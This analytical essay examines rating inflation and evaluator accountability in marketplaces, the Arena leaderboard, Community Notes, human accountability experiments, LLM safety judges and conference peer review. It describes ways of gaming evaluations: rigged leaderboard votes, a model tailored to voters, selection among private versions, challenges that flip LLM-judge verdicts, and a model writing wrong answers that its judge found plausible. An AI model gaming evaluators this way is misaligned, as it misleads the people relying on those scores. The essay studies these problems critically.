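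The term rL is a cost of giving an unwelcome verdict, like the repeat business a New York garage loses when it fails a car. In a marketplace, L is the difference between what a worker can earn after a good rating and after a bad one, so the size of rL depends on how everyone else rates.

Suppose half the workers in a market do good work 80% of the time and the other half do good work 20% of the time. Good work is worth 1 to an employer and bad work nothing. Employers pay each worker the expected value of their work, given their latest rating. Let h be 0.09, and let r vary evenly between 0 and 1 across employers. If every employer starts out honest, a bad rating lowers a worker's pay by 0.36, so employers with an r above 0.25 would rather lie. As more employers lie, a good rating becomes weaker evidence of good work and earns a worker less. The loss from a bad rating therefore shrinks, and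 the market settles where 40% of employers report bad work honestly.

| | Everyone honest | After the market settles |
|---|---|---|
| Employers who report bad work honestly | 100% | 40% |
| Share of ratings that are good | 50% | 80% |
| Pay after a good rating | 0.68 | 0.545 |
| Pay after a bad rating | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Loss from a bad rating | 0.36 | 0.225 |

Good ratings rise from 50% to 80% although nobody's work has changed. Good work still always passes, but the false-pass rate f rises from zero to 60%. The reward for good work, (t − f)V, where V is now the extra pay from a good rating, falls from 0.36 to 0.09. A worker who could choose how hard to try would have much less reason to try hard.

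In this model, a bad rating does less harm as inflation spreads, which slows the inflation and eventually stops it. Filippas and colleagues also describe a process that speeds inflation up on scales with more than two steps, in which the same number of stars becomes more damaging over time. When most workers have five stars, four stars becomes a warning instead of praise. An employer who once gave four for decent work then has to give five to convey the same opinion, even with no wish to flatter anyone. Filippas and colleagues cite another study's finding that nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017 received five stars.

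A change to the platform's rules in March 2015 allowed a test of the explanation. The platform began to publish each worker's average private score, but updated it only after every five new ratings, so workers could not normally tell who had given which score. Until then, the private scores had matched a model's predictions from the written reviews. Afterwards, the private scores rose while the predictions hardly moved. In the researchers' preferred estimate, the gap between the two immediately opened by 0.07 points on the ten-point scale, then widened by about 0.01 points a month.

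These numbers are small, but they matter for the explanation because an employer whose identity is hidden has little reason to fear retaliation. Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers do not want to hurt a worker's prospects. They also mention that workers may have begun asking for good private scores once those scores counted. In a survey reported in the 2019 version, 20% of the platform's employers said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback.

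Hiding the rater did not stop rating inflation. From the beginning, the platform had also revealed both parties' ratings at the same time so that neither could retaliate for a bad rating. Filippas and colleagues cite an experiment at Airbnb which found that simultaneous reveal reduced the share of five-star ratings by only 1.2%. Ratings are useful to later employers only if they affect workers' prospects, and raters are more lenient because of that effect.

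Two other remedies follow from the model. One is to increase h, the satisfaction of being honest. Yelp gives its top reviewers badges and publishes the spread of each reviewer's ratings. Its reviewers also have little personal contact with the businesses they rate, which keeps r low. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?*, an exploratory study of one platform's reviewers, found that h may grow with experience. Newcomers inflated their ratings little, reviewers who had begun to trade favours inflated them more, and veterans became candid again out of commitment to the community. The other remedy is to limit how many top ratings each rater can give. The US Army lets senior officers rate no more than half of their subordinates "most qualified". A marketplace can't easily do the same, because each customer rates only a few sellers, one at a time.

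### Votes that cost the voter nothing

Arena, the best-known leaderboard for language models, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Under this design, one model can gain only if another loses, so the average score cannot drift upwards. The voter also has no relationship with either model and no reason to be lenient.

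Arena turns the votes into scores by finding the numbers that best fit all the results together. A model whose score is D points higher than its opponent's should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points to winning 51.4%.

A voter faces no penalty for an unwelcome verdict, but also none for a wrong one. Nobody compares individual votes with a correct answer, and a visitor who checks the facts gains no more than one who picks the longer answer. In the checking formula, qP is zero, so any gain b makes a dishonest vote worthwhile. Most visitors have nothing to gain, and for them the problem is lack of effort. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI and so competes with free votes, reviewed 500 of them and disagreed with 52%. It attributes this to voters who reward confident language, heavy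 formatting and emojis over correctness. One company's review can't establish an error rate, but the complaint fits what happened with Meta's Llama 4.

In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had customised to appeal to human voters. The version that the public could download was different. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the leaderboard's operator wrote that Meta should have made this clearer. The operator published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the public version to the leaderboard and promised to tighten its rules. The votes for the customised model may all have been sincere, since a developer can game a leaderboard by tailoring a model to what voters like. Zhou's language model similarly learned to write wrong answers that its judge found plausible.

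### What a few hundred added votes can do

Some people do have something to gain, since a high rank is good advertising. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated dishonest voting on a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real votes on 129 models. The researchers added no votes to the real site and warned its operator in September 2024.

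A few hundred added votes were enough to improve a model's rank, but larger gains took more. Under ideal conditions for the manipulator, the most effective strategies raised models by about ten places on average with 20,000 votes, or little more than 1% of the total. In a more realistic test with 25 models, the average gain was three to five places. Up to 100,000 honest votes cast at the same time reduced the gains by only about one place.

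*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, another simulation from 2025, concluded that about a thousand votes could alter the leaderboard. Its researchers worked with Chatbot Arena's developers on countermeasures, some of which the site already had, and estimated that these make manipulation much more expensive.

A model's rank is easier to change than its score, because neighbouring models are often almost tied. The Decoder reports in *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing 0.003% of the votes on one platform changed which model came first. Even when every vote is honest, a principal who treats first and second place as meaningfully different is relying on a handful of votes.

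Min and colleagues tested three defences:

- **Suspending users who keep casting the same vote.** This removed about 80% of the gain from one simple strategy, even when the rule tolerated 100 repetitions. It does nothing against strategies that don't repeat themselves.
- **Comparing each user's votes with normal voting.** A statistical test caught two kinds of manipulation. One of them could be adapted so that the test caught only 20% of cases, at little cost to its effect, and a third kind was hard to detect from the start.
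- **Discarding surprising votes.** The site would ignore a vote for a model that past results made a clear underdog. The strictest version cut the gain from nine or ten places to six or seven.

Discarding surprising votes also damages honest results, because disagreement with earlier voters often isn't a sign of error. Suppose one model beats another 75% of the time, and the site throws out any win by a model with less than a 30% chance of winning. All of the weaker model's honest wins disappear, and the stronger model appears to win 100% of the time. If past voters had underrated a model, its rating would be hard to correct.

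LMArena relies mostly on making votes harder to cast in bulk. Its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) lists bot protection, an automated check on every chat and vote, a daily limit per IP address and a search for malicious users. LMArena also promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so that outsiders could reproduce the scores. In September 2025 the site added another filter that removes some votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

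Since May 2026, Arena's scores have included votes from ordinary chats that the site converts into contests between two models, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena found that people favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. It now estimates both biases and removes their effects from the scores. Like the corrections for LLM judges, this form of reweighting works only for biases that someone has thought to measure.

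In June 2026 Arena launched a separate leaderboard for AI agents that relies less on votes and more on behaviour, such as whether users download the files an agent produces or have to correct it. Users have no reason to download a file just to flatter a model, so kindness or carelessness is less likely to inflate these signals. But they introduce other errors. The first version of one score measured how well a model fixed a mistake after a user's correction, so a model could earn credit only after making a mistake, and more mistakes gave it more chances. Arena replaced the formula in September. In October it began using an LLM judge for part of another score, to decide whether a failed command was the agent's fault. Arena has also launched a leaderboard that adjusts voters' preferences to account for factual accuracy, which addresses the complaint about confident wrong answers more directly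 than any limit on voting.

None of these changes holds individual voters accountable for their votes. Arena blocks, discards or corrects votes in bulk, and a voter whose judgment is consistently poor faces no penalty.

### Choosing the best of many entries

Developers can also influence their scores by choosing what to enter. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million contests and 243 models, and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model before release and published only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than its rivals.

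Part of the benefit from private testing is luck. A score based on a limited number of votes is partly noise, so the highest of many scores has probably been raised by noise. If 27 equally good versions each receive a score with a standard error of σ, the highest score will on average overstate that version's quality by about 2σ.

In its reply, Arena put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that it fades as new votes come in. It objected that a larger estimate, of more than 100 points, came from a simulation whose noise level the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Eleven points is a small advantage, enough to win 51.6% of contests against an equally good model. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the number of votes. Arena also mentioned a score with a margin of 27 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error (σ) is about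 14 points, and the best of 27 such scores would be too high by about 28 points.

Arena is right that fresh votes remove this kind of error, but they do so only gradually if the old votes stay in the calculation. An excess of 11 points from 3,000 votes shrinks to 6.6 after another 2,000, and to about 1 after another 27,000.

New votes don't remove an advantage gained by matching voters' taste. If one of 27 versions scores well because it uses more headings and flattery, new voters will like it for the same reasons. Arena argues that private testing helps developers find their best models, and that any substantial gain has to come from real improvement. That is true only to the extent that voters prefer better answers. Private testing works like the best-of-16 selection in Zhou's coding experiment, which raised the judge's scores far more than correctness.

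Singh and colleagues also found that companies with closed models received much more of the data that voters generate. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received about 30%. To test whether the data helps, they trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that an LLM judge grades it, so the result does not show how human voters would have responded. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but training on the kinds of questions voters ask would probably still give a model some advantage with those voters.

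The two sides' dispute over fairness is more about access than about facts. Arena replied that it had published its rules on private testing in March 2024, that any developer may enter as many versions as the site has room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in the first months of 2025. But even under the same rules, a company that builds more versions gets more chances at a high score.

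The researchers asked the site for five changes. Two were to publish every result, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer could test at a time, for example to three. The other three concerned which models the site shows to voters and which it retires. The researchers had found that 205 of the 243 models no longer appeared in the contests, though only 47 were on the official list of retired models.

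Arena has kept a public list of retired models since June 2025. It has not adopted the two proposals on private testing, but labels some scores as tentative instead. From May 2025, if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, the score was "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Since September 2025, the site has marked a score as "preliminary" if the model was first tested anonymously and does not yet have enough fresh votes. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also required a developer that wanted an early listing to confirm in writing that it would release the same model that voters had seen. If the released model differs, Arena takes it off the leaderboard until it can be tested again. Arena's later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows several private versions and states no maximum. A developer may withdraw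 an unreleased model before its score has settled, and Arena shares the results of such tests only with the developer.

The rule about matching models penalizes the evaluated party, not the evaluator, and covers only the trick that caused the trouble with Llama 4. The label addresses luck but not the voters' taste. Publishing every private result would do more, because principals could then see that a score was the best of 27 and discount it.

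### Raters who answer for their ratings

Community Notes, on the social network X, holds individual raters to account. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. Under rules X had published by 2025, a rater's standing goes up when a rating matches the note's eventual status and down when it contradicts it. Only ratings made before the status is public count, so raters cannot copy the result. New members need a standing of five before they may write notes, and the algorithm excludes from its later calculations raters who match the outcome less than about two-thirds of the time.

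A simple majority does not decide the outcome. The algorithm explains each rating as a sum:

rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

It estimates all of these from past ratings, and X shows a note only if the helpfulness term is high enough. When one political camp likes a note and the other does not, the viewpoint term accounts for most of the split, so the note's helpfulness estimate stays low. The leniency term addresses the problem that ruined the marketplace ratings. Someone who rates every note helpful gets a high leniency estimate, so their approval counts for little.

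The main objection is that the ratings determine a note's eventual status, so the scheme rewards agreement with the consensus whether or not the consensus is true. Suppose a rater is 90% sure that a note is accurate but thinks that, if it reaches a status, there is only a 30% chance that the others will find it helpful. If raters gain one point of standing for matching the status and lose one for contradicting it, an honest rating loses 0.4 points on average and a dishonest one gains 0.4. Not rating the note leaves the rater's standing unchanged, so an honest but cautious rater will skip the notes where an independent opinion would be most useful. Formal schemes that pay people for agreeing with each other have the same problem.

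Requiring agreement across camps weakens the objection but does not remove it. A rater who wants to match the outcome has to predict what both sides will accept, which is a better guide to accuracy than one side's opinion. But both sides can share a mistake, as LLM judges from different developers do, and an accurate note can remain unpopular with one side.

The weakness is clearest when raters coordinate. Members of a group that rates together lose standing and eventually influence if they fail to decide the outcome, but if they succeed, the penalty falls on those who disagreed. For example, an honest rater who has matched the outcome on 24 of 30 notes has a match rate of 80%. If a group had reversed the outcome on five of those 24, the same ratings would give a match rate of 63%, and the algorithm would drop the rater. The viewpoint term offers some protection because it treats people who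 always rate alike as a single camp and gives a note little credit for their agreement. This protection is weakest when few others have rated the note.

Holding raters accountable to the outcome therefore strengthens whichever raters already decide outcomes. X could tie raters' standing to accuracy by having independent fact-checkers examine a random sample of notes and scoring raters against their findings. These checks would cost money, and both sides would have to trust the fact-checkers.

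## Telling judges that their verdicts have consequences

A Community Notes rater who wants to keep a good record has to guess what other raters will accept. Psychologists have seen the same response in experiments where they ask people to justify their opinions to an audience, along with other responses, some more useful and some more harmful. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and asked when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse.

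Tetlock told Beck in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect, don't know what that audience thinks, and are under no pressure to justify something they have already said or done. Beck adds from the review that it helps if people believe the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy, and that people who think the audience has no right to influence them may argue their own view harder or stop trying.

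### Why the audience and the timing matter

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested several of these conditions. They asked 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. One group believed that its answers were confidential. Everyone else expected to defend their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of them knew nothing about this person's views, some expected a consistent liberal and others expected a consistent conservative. Within each group, some people wrote down their thoughts before stating an opinion and others afterwards.

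The researchers scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who sees only one side of an issue scores 1, and someone who acknowledges two sides without connecting them scores 3. The opinion scale also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for more liberal views.

| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, opinion first |
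|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People who thought first without knowing their audience's views had the most complex thoughts, apparently because they tried to anticipate a critic's objections. Those who thought first and knew the audience's views moved their own opinions towards them, by 0.69 points for a liberal audience and 0.43 for a conservative one.

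Accountability had the reverse effect on people who had already stated an opinion. Their thoughts were simpler than those of people who answered to nobody, because they spent their effort justifying that opinion. Tetlock and colleagues had expected people to defend a stated opinion even in private, but those who answered to nobody did not.

Everyone in the accountable groups learned about the conversation before giving an opinion, so advance warning alone did not produce careful thought. People also needed a chance to think through the issue before committing to an opinion. A principal could therefore have inspectors record their evidence before they enter a verdict.

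The experiment measured how people thought. It couldn't measure whether they were right, because there are no correct answers on capital punishment to check their views against. The effect was also modest. Even the most thoughtful group averaged about 2, which is below the score for acknowledging two sides.

Evaluators usually know what the people they deal with want to hear. A garage owner, for example, knows that a customer wants the car to pass. *Do the Right Thing* describes a similar problem among advertising professionals in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever their own constituency found acceptable rather than the most accurate information. An examiner who retests a random sample of cars is a better audience, because the garage can predict the examiner's verdict on a car only by inspecting it properly.

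### Fewer errors or different errors

Accountability can also change which errors an evaluator makes without making the evaluator better at the task. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, illustrate this with intelligence analysts who must decide whether a country is building nuclear weapons. A country that is building them can look innocent, and an innocent country can look guilty. Pressure can't remove the errors in these cases, but it leads analysts to raise more false alarms if they fear missing a weapons programme, or to miss more programmes if they fear raising false alarms.

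Suppose an evaluator gives each item a suspicion score. Good items average 0 and bad items average 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the evaluator fails everything above 0.5, it passes 31% of bad items and fails 31% of good ones. If the principal then complains about false passes and the evaluator lowers its cutoff to −0.5, it passes only 7% of bad items but fails 69% of good ones.

The evaluator has become harsher but no better at telling good items from bad. If closer examination had put the two averages 2 apart, a cutoff halfway between them would have reduced both error rates to 16%. It therefore takes both rates to tell whether accountability has improved an evaluator or only moved its cutoff.

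### Answering for the method or for the result

Evaluators can be held accountable for how they reach a verdict (process accountability) or for whether it is right (outcome accountability). They face consequences for breaking procedure in the first case and for being wrong in the second.

Laboratory experiments mostly favour process accountability over outcome accountability (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014, *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*). For example, process accountability has made people better calibrated when estimating probabilities and less likely to keep investing in a failing project. One explanation is that a demand for good results causes stress but gives no guidance on how to achieve them.

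Patil and colleagues doubt that these findings carry over to real organisations. In most of the experiments, people did not know which methods their evaluators preferred, and this uncertainty encourages careful thought. Employers normally tell staff which procedures to follow, so staff can follow them for show. The experiments also tended to treat the process groups with more respect. Those groups usually expected an interview about their reasoning, while the outcome groups in several studies simply received a bonus for good results.

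The advantage of process accountability also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgments from several cues. Process accountability improved their judgments when each cue simply added to or subtracted from the answer, but not when the cues interacted. For example, an inspector can add up points for worn tyres and dim headlights, but a missing check in a computer program may be harmless or disastrous depending on the rest of the code.

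De Langhe and colleagues explain that process accountability makes people analyse cues more carefully but does not help them compare a whole case with cases they remember. In their summary, they say only that the advantage of process accountability does not extend to complex tasks. Patil and colleagues make the stronger claim that outcome accountability leads to better performance on those tasks.

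An experiment in a forecasting tournament compared the two forms from August 2014 to June 2015, much longer than a laboratory session. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored the tournament. The experiment's 1,850 participants estimated probabilities for up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before a given date, and could revise their estimates until the question closed.

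Everyone received the same training, and the organisers then randomly assigned people to be held accountable for accuracy, for method, or for both equally. Half of the method score came from behaviour such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated the written reasoning.

The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. On a question with two options, a forecaster who gives 75% to the correct one scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. The table shows the score of each group's average forecast and the fixed probability on the correct answer that would earn the same score on a two-option question.

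| Accountable for | Brier score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 63% |
| Both | 0.30 | 61% |
| Process | 0.33 | 59% |
| Nothing | 0.41 | 55% |

The outcome group's lead over the process group grew during the season. The gap between individual forecasters was smaller than the gap between the group averages, with the typical process forecaster scoring only about 0.02 worse than the typical outcome forecaster. People held accountable for both process and outcomes did as well as those held accountable for outcomes alone.

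The last row of the table is weaker evidence. The organisers did not randomly assign people between this group and the other three, and its members faced easier entry requirements and received no training. The lack of training probably wasn't the reason for their poor score, because a separate set of untrained forecasters who were held accountable for outcomes scored 0.27. But the groups may have differed in other ways.

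The process group, which was rewarded for good method, made worse forecasts than the group rewarded for accuracy. This is surprising because forecasters who behaved in the rewarded ways had been more accurate in the previous three years. In this experiment too, forecasters who reported using the recommended methods were more accurate, whichever group they were in. Perhaps good forecasters update often and cite sources because they are engaged with the question, and rewarding others for doing the same does not make them equally engaged. Deliberate gaming would have been difficult because the organisers kept the exact formula secret.

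Accountability for method made the process group's explanations more persuasive but did not improve its forecasts. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of the explanations they saw from this group, compared with 8.2% from the outcome group. This benefited readers, because 85% of all such changes were improvements, but the average improvement was no larger for explanations from the process group.

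The tournament suited outcome accountability because every question had a clear answer within months and forecasters received several results a month. An evaluator of essays or long-term safety may never get feedback on whether its verdicts were right. People can also game accuracy scores, and Tetlock and Mellers warn that managers could take on more easy questions or reclassify errors as "almost right". A principal who back-checks an evaluator should therefore choose which verdicts to check, rather than let the evaluator choose.

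### Threatening the model under evaluation

A developer can easily tell an LLM judge that its verdicts matter. *Context Over Content* tests what happens when the judge's instructions mention consequences for the model being evaluated. Three open models served as judges, labeling each of 1,520 answers safe or unsafe. Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 answered directly, while a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning first.

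In the baseline, the judge's standing instructions said only that it was a helpful AI assistant. Three other versions added a short message about the evaluation. One said that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, another that they would be permanently withdrawn, and the last that models with consistently high scores would be released to millions of users. Three judges gave a total of 18,240 verdicts across the four versions.

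There were four kinds of answer: clearly safe, refusal, overtly harmful and borderline. A borderline answer might describe dangerous chemical reactions as if they were general knowledge and leave out the safety advice. Most of the answers were to questions from the safety benchmarks HarmBench and WildGuard.

The paper's headline result is that DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% of borderline HarmBench answers as unsafe in the baseline, but only 23.3% when the message promised release for high scores. The researchers had expected this message to make judges stricter, since more users would be exposed to any harm. But a high score benefits the evaluated model in all three versions, and one would expect the same leniency from a human rater who is reluctant to harm the person being rated, as many marketplace customers are.

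### Recalculating the effect

The average effect is smaller than the main text of *Context Over Content* reports. The paper gives a mean change of −2.2 to −3.5 points for each judge and message, and describes these figures as averages over HarmBench and WildGuard. The full results in its appendix do not support that description, and five of the nine figures match the averages for HarmBench alone. The table shows the change in the share of answers that each judge flagged as unsafe, recalculated from the appendix and averaged over the three messages and four kinds of answer.

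| Judge | HarmBench | WildGuard | Both | Published figure for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | −2.7 | +0.4 | −1.1 | −2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −2.9 | −0.2 | −1.6 | −2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −2.4 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −3.1 |
| Average | −2.7 | −0.5 | −1.6 | −2.9 |

The corrected average is a little over half the published one. When both datasets are included, all nine combinations of judge and message still lean towards leniency, but on WildGuard two of the three judges show almost no effect.

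The paper also counts 58 of 72 results as lenient and calculates that chance alone would produce that many less than once in a thousand times. In the appendix, however, 46 results are lenient, 16 are stricter and 10 show no change, so even counting the unchanged results as lenient gives only 56. Without the unchanged results, 46 out of 62 would still be unlikely if the results were independent, but they are not, because the three messages share the same answers and baseline. On WildGuard alone, 16 results are lenient and 13 are stricter.

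The 9.8-point fall is the largest of these 72 results, so it is probably partly due to luck, like the best score among Meta's 27 test versions. It amounts to about 15 of 150 answers and comes from the only judge that ran with some randomness in its output. The 18,240 verdicts include no second baseline run to show how much that judge's verdicts vary from run to run.

Some of the leniency also made the judges more accurate. Clearly safe answers and refusals should pass, so flagging fewer of them means fewer false alarms. When the message threatened retraining, Qwen flagged 32.7% of borderline answers on HarmBench instead of 38.7%, but it also flagged fewer clearly safe ones, 7.3% instead of 10.0%. The earlier example with suspicion scores reproduces these figures almost exactly if the cutoff rises from 1.28 to 1.45 and the two averages stay 1 apart. In this case the message moved the judge's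 cutoff without changing its ability to tell the two kinds of answer apart.

It is also debatable whether the borderline answers should fail. The researchers wrote them to be ambiguous, and even in the baseline the judges flagged only 33% to 43% of them on the two safety benchmarks. The overtly harmful answers are a better test of false passes. Detection of these fell by an average of 2.2 points on HarmBench and 0.8 on WildGuard.

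The experiment cannot show that the consequences caused the change, either. Each message also told the judge that it was taking part in an important evaluation, which the baseline did not mention. A control message of similar length and tone that described no consequences would have separated the two explanations.

### Reasoning that never mentions the threat

The researchers also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that the messages had influenced it. They report that none of the 4,560 passages mentioned the consequences, and conclude that a developer who reads a judge's reasoning would not notice the bias.

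But finding no matches at all is suspicious. The search terms included ordinary words such as "production" and "consequence", and the phrase "I need to be careful". At least a few of these should appear by chance in thousands of passages about harmful requests, so the search may not have processed the reasoning text properly. The appendix also covers only about 3,460 of the 4,560 verdicts, and some of its figures for DeepSeek-R1 on MT-Bench are based on as few as 9 of 80 answers.

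The conclusion could still be right, since a message can influence a verdict without appearing in the reasoning, but this search is weak evidence for it. The abstract in the paper's later listing at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, repeats the same figures, including the 9.8-point fall and the lack of any matches. The evidence is better for a small lenient shift on HarmBench than for the shift being general or invisible.

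Developers can easily avoid the problem by leaving what will happen to the evaluated model out of the judge's instructions. *Context Over Content* recommends research on such blind evaluation, along with training that keeps the stakes from affecting judges' verdicts.

### Consequences for the judge itself

This experiment did not test accountability for judges, because only the evaluated model had anything to gain or lose. Testing it would require a message about the judge's own accuracy. Researchers could tell one group of judges that experts will check a fifth of their verdicts and that the developer will stop using judges that make many errors. Another group could receive a message of the same length with no mention of checks. The items would need known answers, and the researchers would have to report false passes and false alarms separately.

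The experiments on people suggest keeping the wording neutral. A message that says the developer is especially worried about unsafe answers reveals what the audience wants, so the judge may move its cutoff. A message that promises to check passes and fails equally gives no such hint. It is unclear whether language models respond to this difference as people do, since they may treat any mention of checking as another style instruction.

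### Verdicts that change when someone objects

People who have committed to an opinion tend to defend it when they expect to be challenged, but some LLM judges change their verdicts when challenged. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose the better answer in each of 100 pairs, then challenged the choice in the same conversation. They did this by expressing doubt, saying that outside experts disagreed, or arguing for one of the answers.

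The judges changed only 2 of 200 verdicts when they saw the same question again, and none after a neutral request to reconsider. But they reversed 49% of their verdicts when a challenge favoured the answer they had rejected. The most effective challenge, a claim that experts disagreed, reversed 74%, although it contained no information about the answers.

A second test randomised which answer each challenge favoured, so some challenges supported the judge's original choice. The judges reversed 19.4% of their verdicts, and 31.7% when the challenge cited experts. But they did not move towards the favoured answer, which they chose 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after a neutral request. Dutta and Moharir conclude that challenges unsettle a judge's verdicts without giving the challenger control over the result.

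That conclusion does not explain the difference between the two tests. The figures from the second test imply that the judges reversed about 18% of verdicts when the challenge favoured the other answer, and about 21% when it supported the verdict. Yet in the first test, where every challenge favoured the other answer, they reversed 49%. Different wording in the challenges might explain this. Until someone explains the gap, the 49% figure is an uncertain estimate of how often an objection succeeds.

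If this is accurate, objecting is an easy way to game a judge. A developer would challenge every loss and accept every win, as in the first test. The judges initially agreed with people on 68% of the pairs that had human ratings. When challenged, they reversed 45% of these correct verdicts and 54% of the incorrect ones. Out of 100 verdicts, the objections therefore reversed about 31 correct ones and corrected about 17 incorrect ones, so agreement with people fell to about 55%, not much better than a coin toss.

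The judges' reported confidence did not help identify the vulnerable verdicts, because it was always at least 70 out of 100. Disagreement between the two judges was more informative, with a reversal rate of 75% for pairs on which they had initially disagreed and 43% for the rest. A leaderboard would be most vulnerable on these close decisions.

More objections did not always produce more reversals. When the judges faced a series of challenges, 10% of verdicts differed from the original after an expression of doubt, 39% after an appeal to experts, and then 19% after an argument about the answers. Some verdicts had evidently changed back, so the final verdict could depend on when the challenges stopped.

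Both judges came from the same company and were old models by late 2026, so current judges may be harder to sway. The risk also exists only where the evaluated party, or someone acting for it, can reply to the judge, and many evaluations end with the first verdict.

Where appeals are useful, Dutta and Moharir suggest that the judge should have to identify a substantive error before changing its verdict, and that developers should keep the original and revised verdicts separate. They did not test either measure. Another option is to send the appeal to a person or a different judge who sees neither the first verdict nor the objection.

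## Reviewers whose own papers are at stake

A scientific conference can take something valuable from its human reviewers, whereas an LLM judge loses nothing when it is told about consequences. Several machine learning conferences now threaten to reject a careless reviewer's own papers. In 2026, one of them rejected papers by nearly 400 reviewers who had used language models after agreeing not to.

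Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which review full papers and often carry as much prestige as journals. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, describe reviewing at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had 17,886 reviewers and accepted 26.6% of its 24,661 submissions. About four reviewers read each paper, scored it from 1 to 6 and recommended a decision. A more senior researcher, the area chair, weighed their reviews and made a recommendation to the organisers. The reviewer is the evaluator, the author is the evaluated party, and the principals are the conference and its readers.

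Reviewers are unpaid, and many are graduate students or other early-career researchers, as Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* ICML aimed to give each reviewer five or six papers and allowed no reduced loads. A careless review saves hours, and authors can't hold it against anyone because they don't know who reviewed their papers. Zhong (2026), in *Position*, argues that reviewers can be dismissive or inconsistent with near impunity unless their behavior is extreme enough to trigger formal intervention.

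Carelessness is also hard to prove. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which only one of 79 reviews caught a flaw that researchers had planted in a paper. Most decisions have no agreed right answer either. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) cites a 2021 test at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, in which two committees judged the same papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

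Anonymity protects reviewers from the consequences of an unwelcome verdict. Someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website used by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and released the names of many authors and reviewers. ICLR (2026) reports that attempts at collusion, threats and harassment followed, and that reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. The organisers restored all scores to their pre-discussion values and gave every paper a new area chair.

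### Putting a reviewer's papers at risk

Under reciprocal reviewing, people who submit papers must also review. According to *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, ICML required each submission's authors to nominate a qualified co-author as a reviewer, and anyone with four or more submissions had to serve in some role. The organisers know who wrote each review, so they can punish a reviewer without revealing the name to authors. According to ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, reviewers who neglect their duties may have all their papers desk-rejected, which means rejected regardless of merit or what the reviews say. Neglect includes missing deadlines, writing poor reviews and breaking the rules on LLMs.

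The computer vision conference CVPR used desk rejection as a penalty in 2025, when it rejected 19 papers that it would otherwise have accepted. Zhong writes that most of these cases involved reviewers who had abandoned their duties altogether. A reviewer who writes "needs more experiments" on every paper may do as much damage, but few organisers would throw out months of someone's research over it. Zhong therefore considers desk rejection too blunt for ordinary carelessness.

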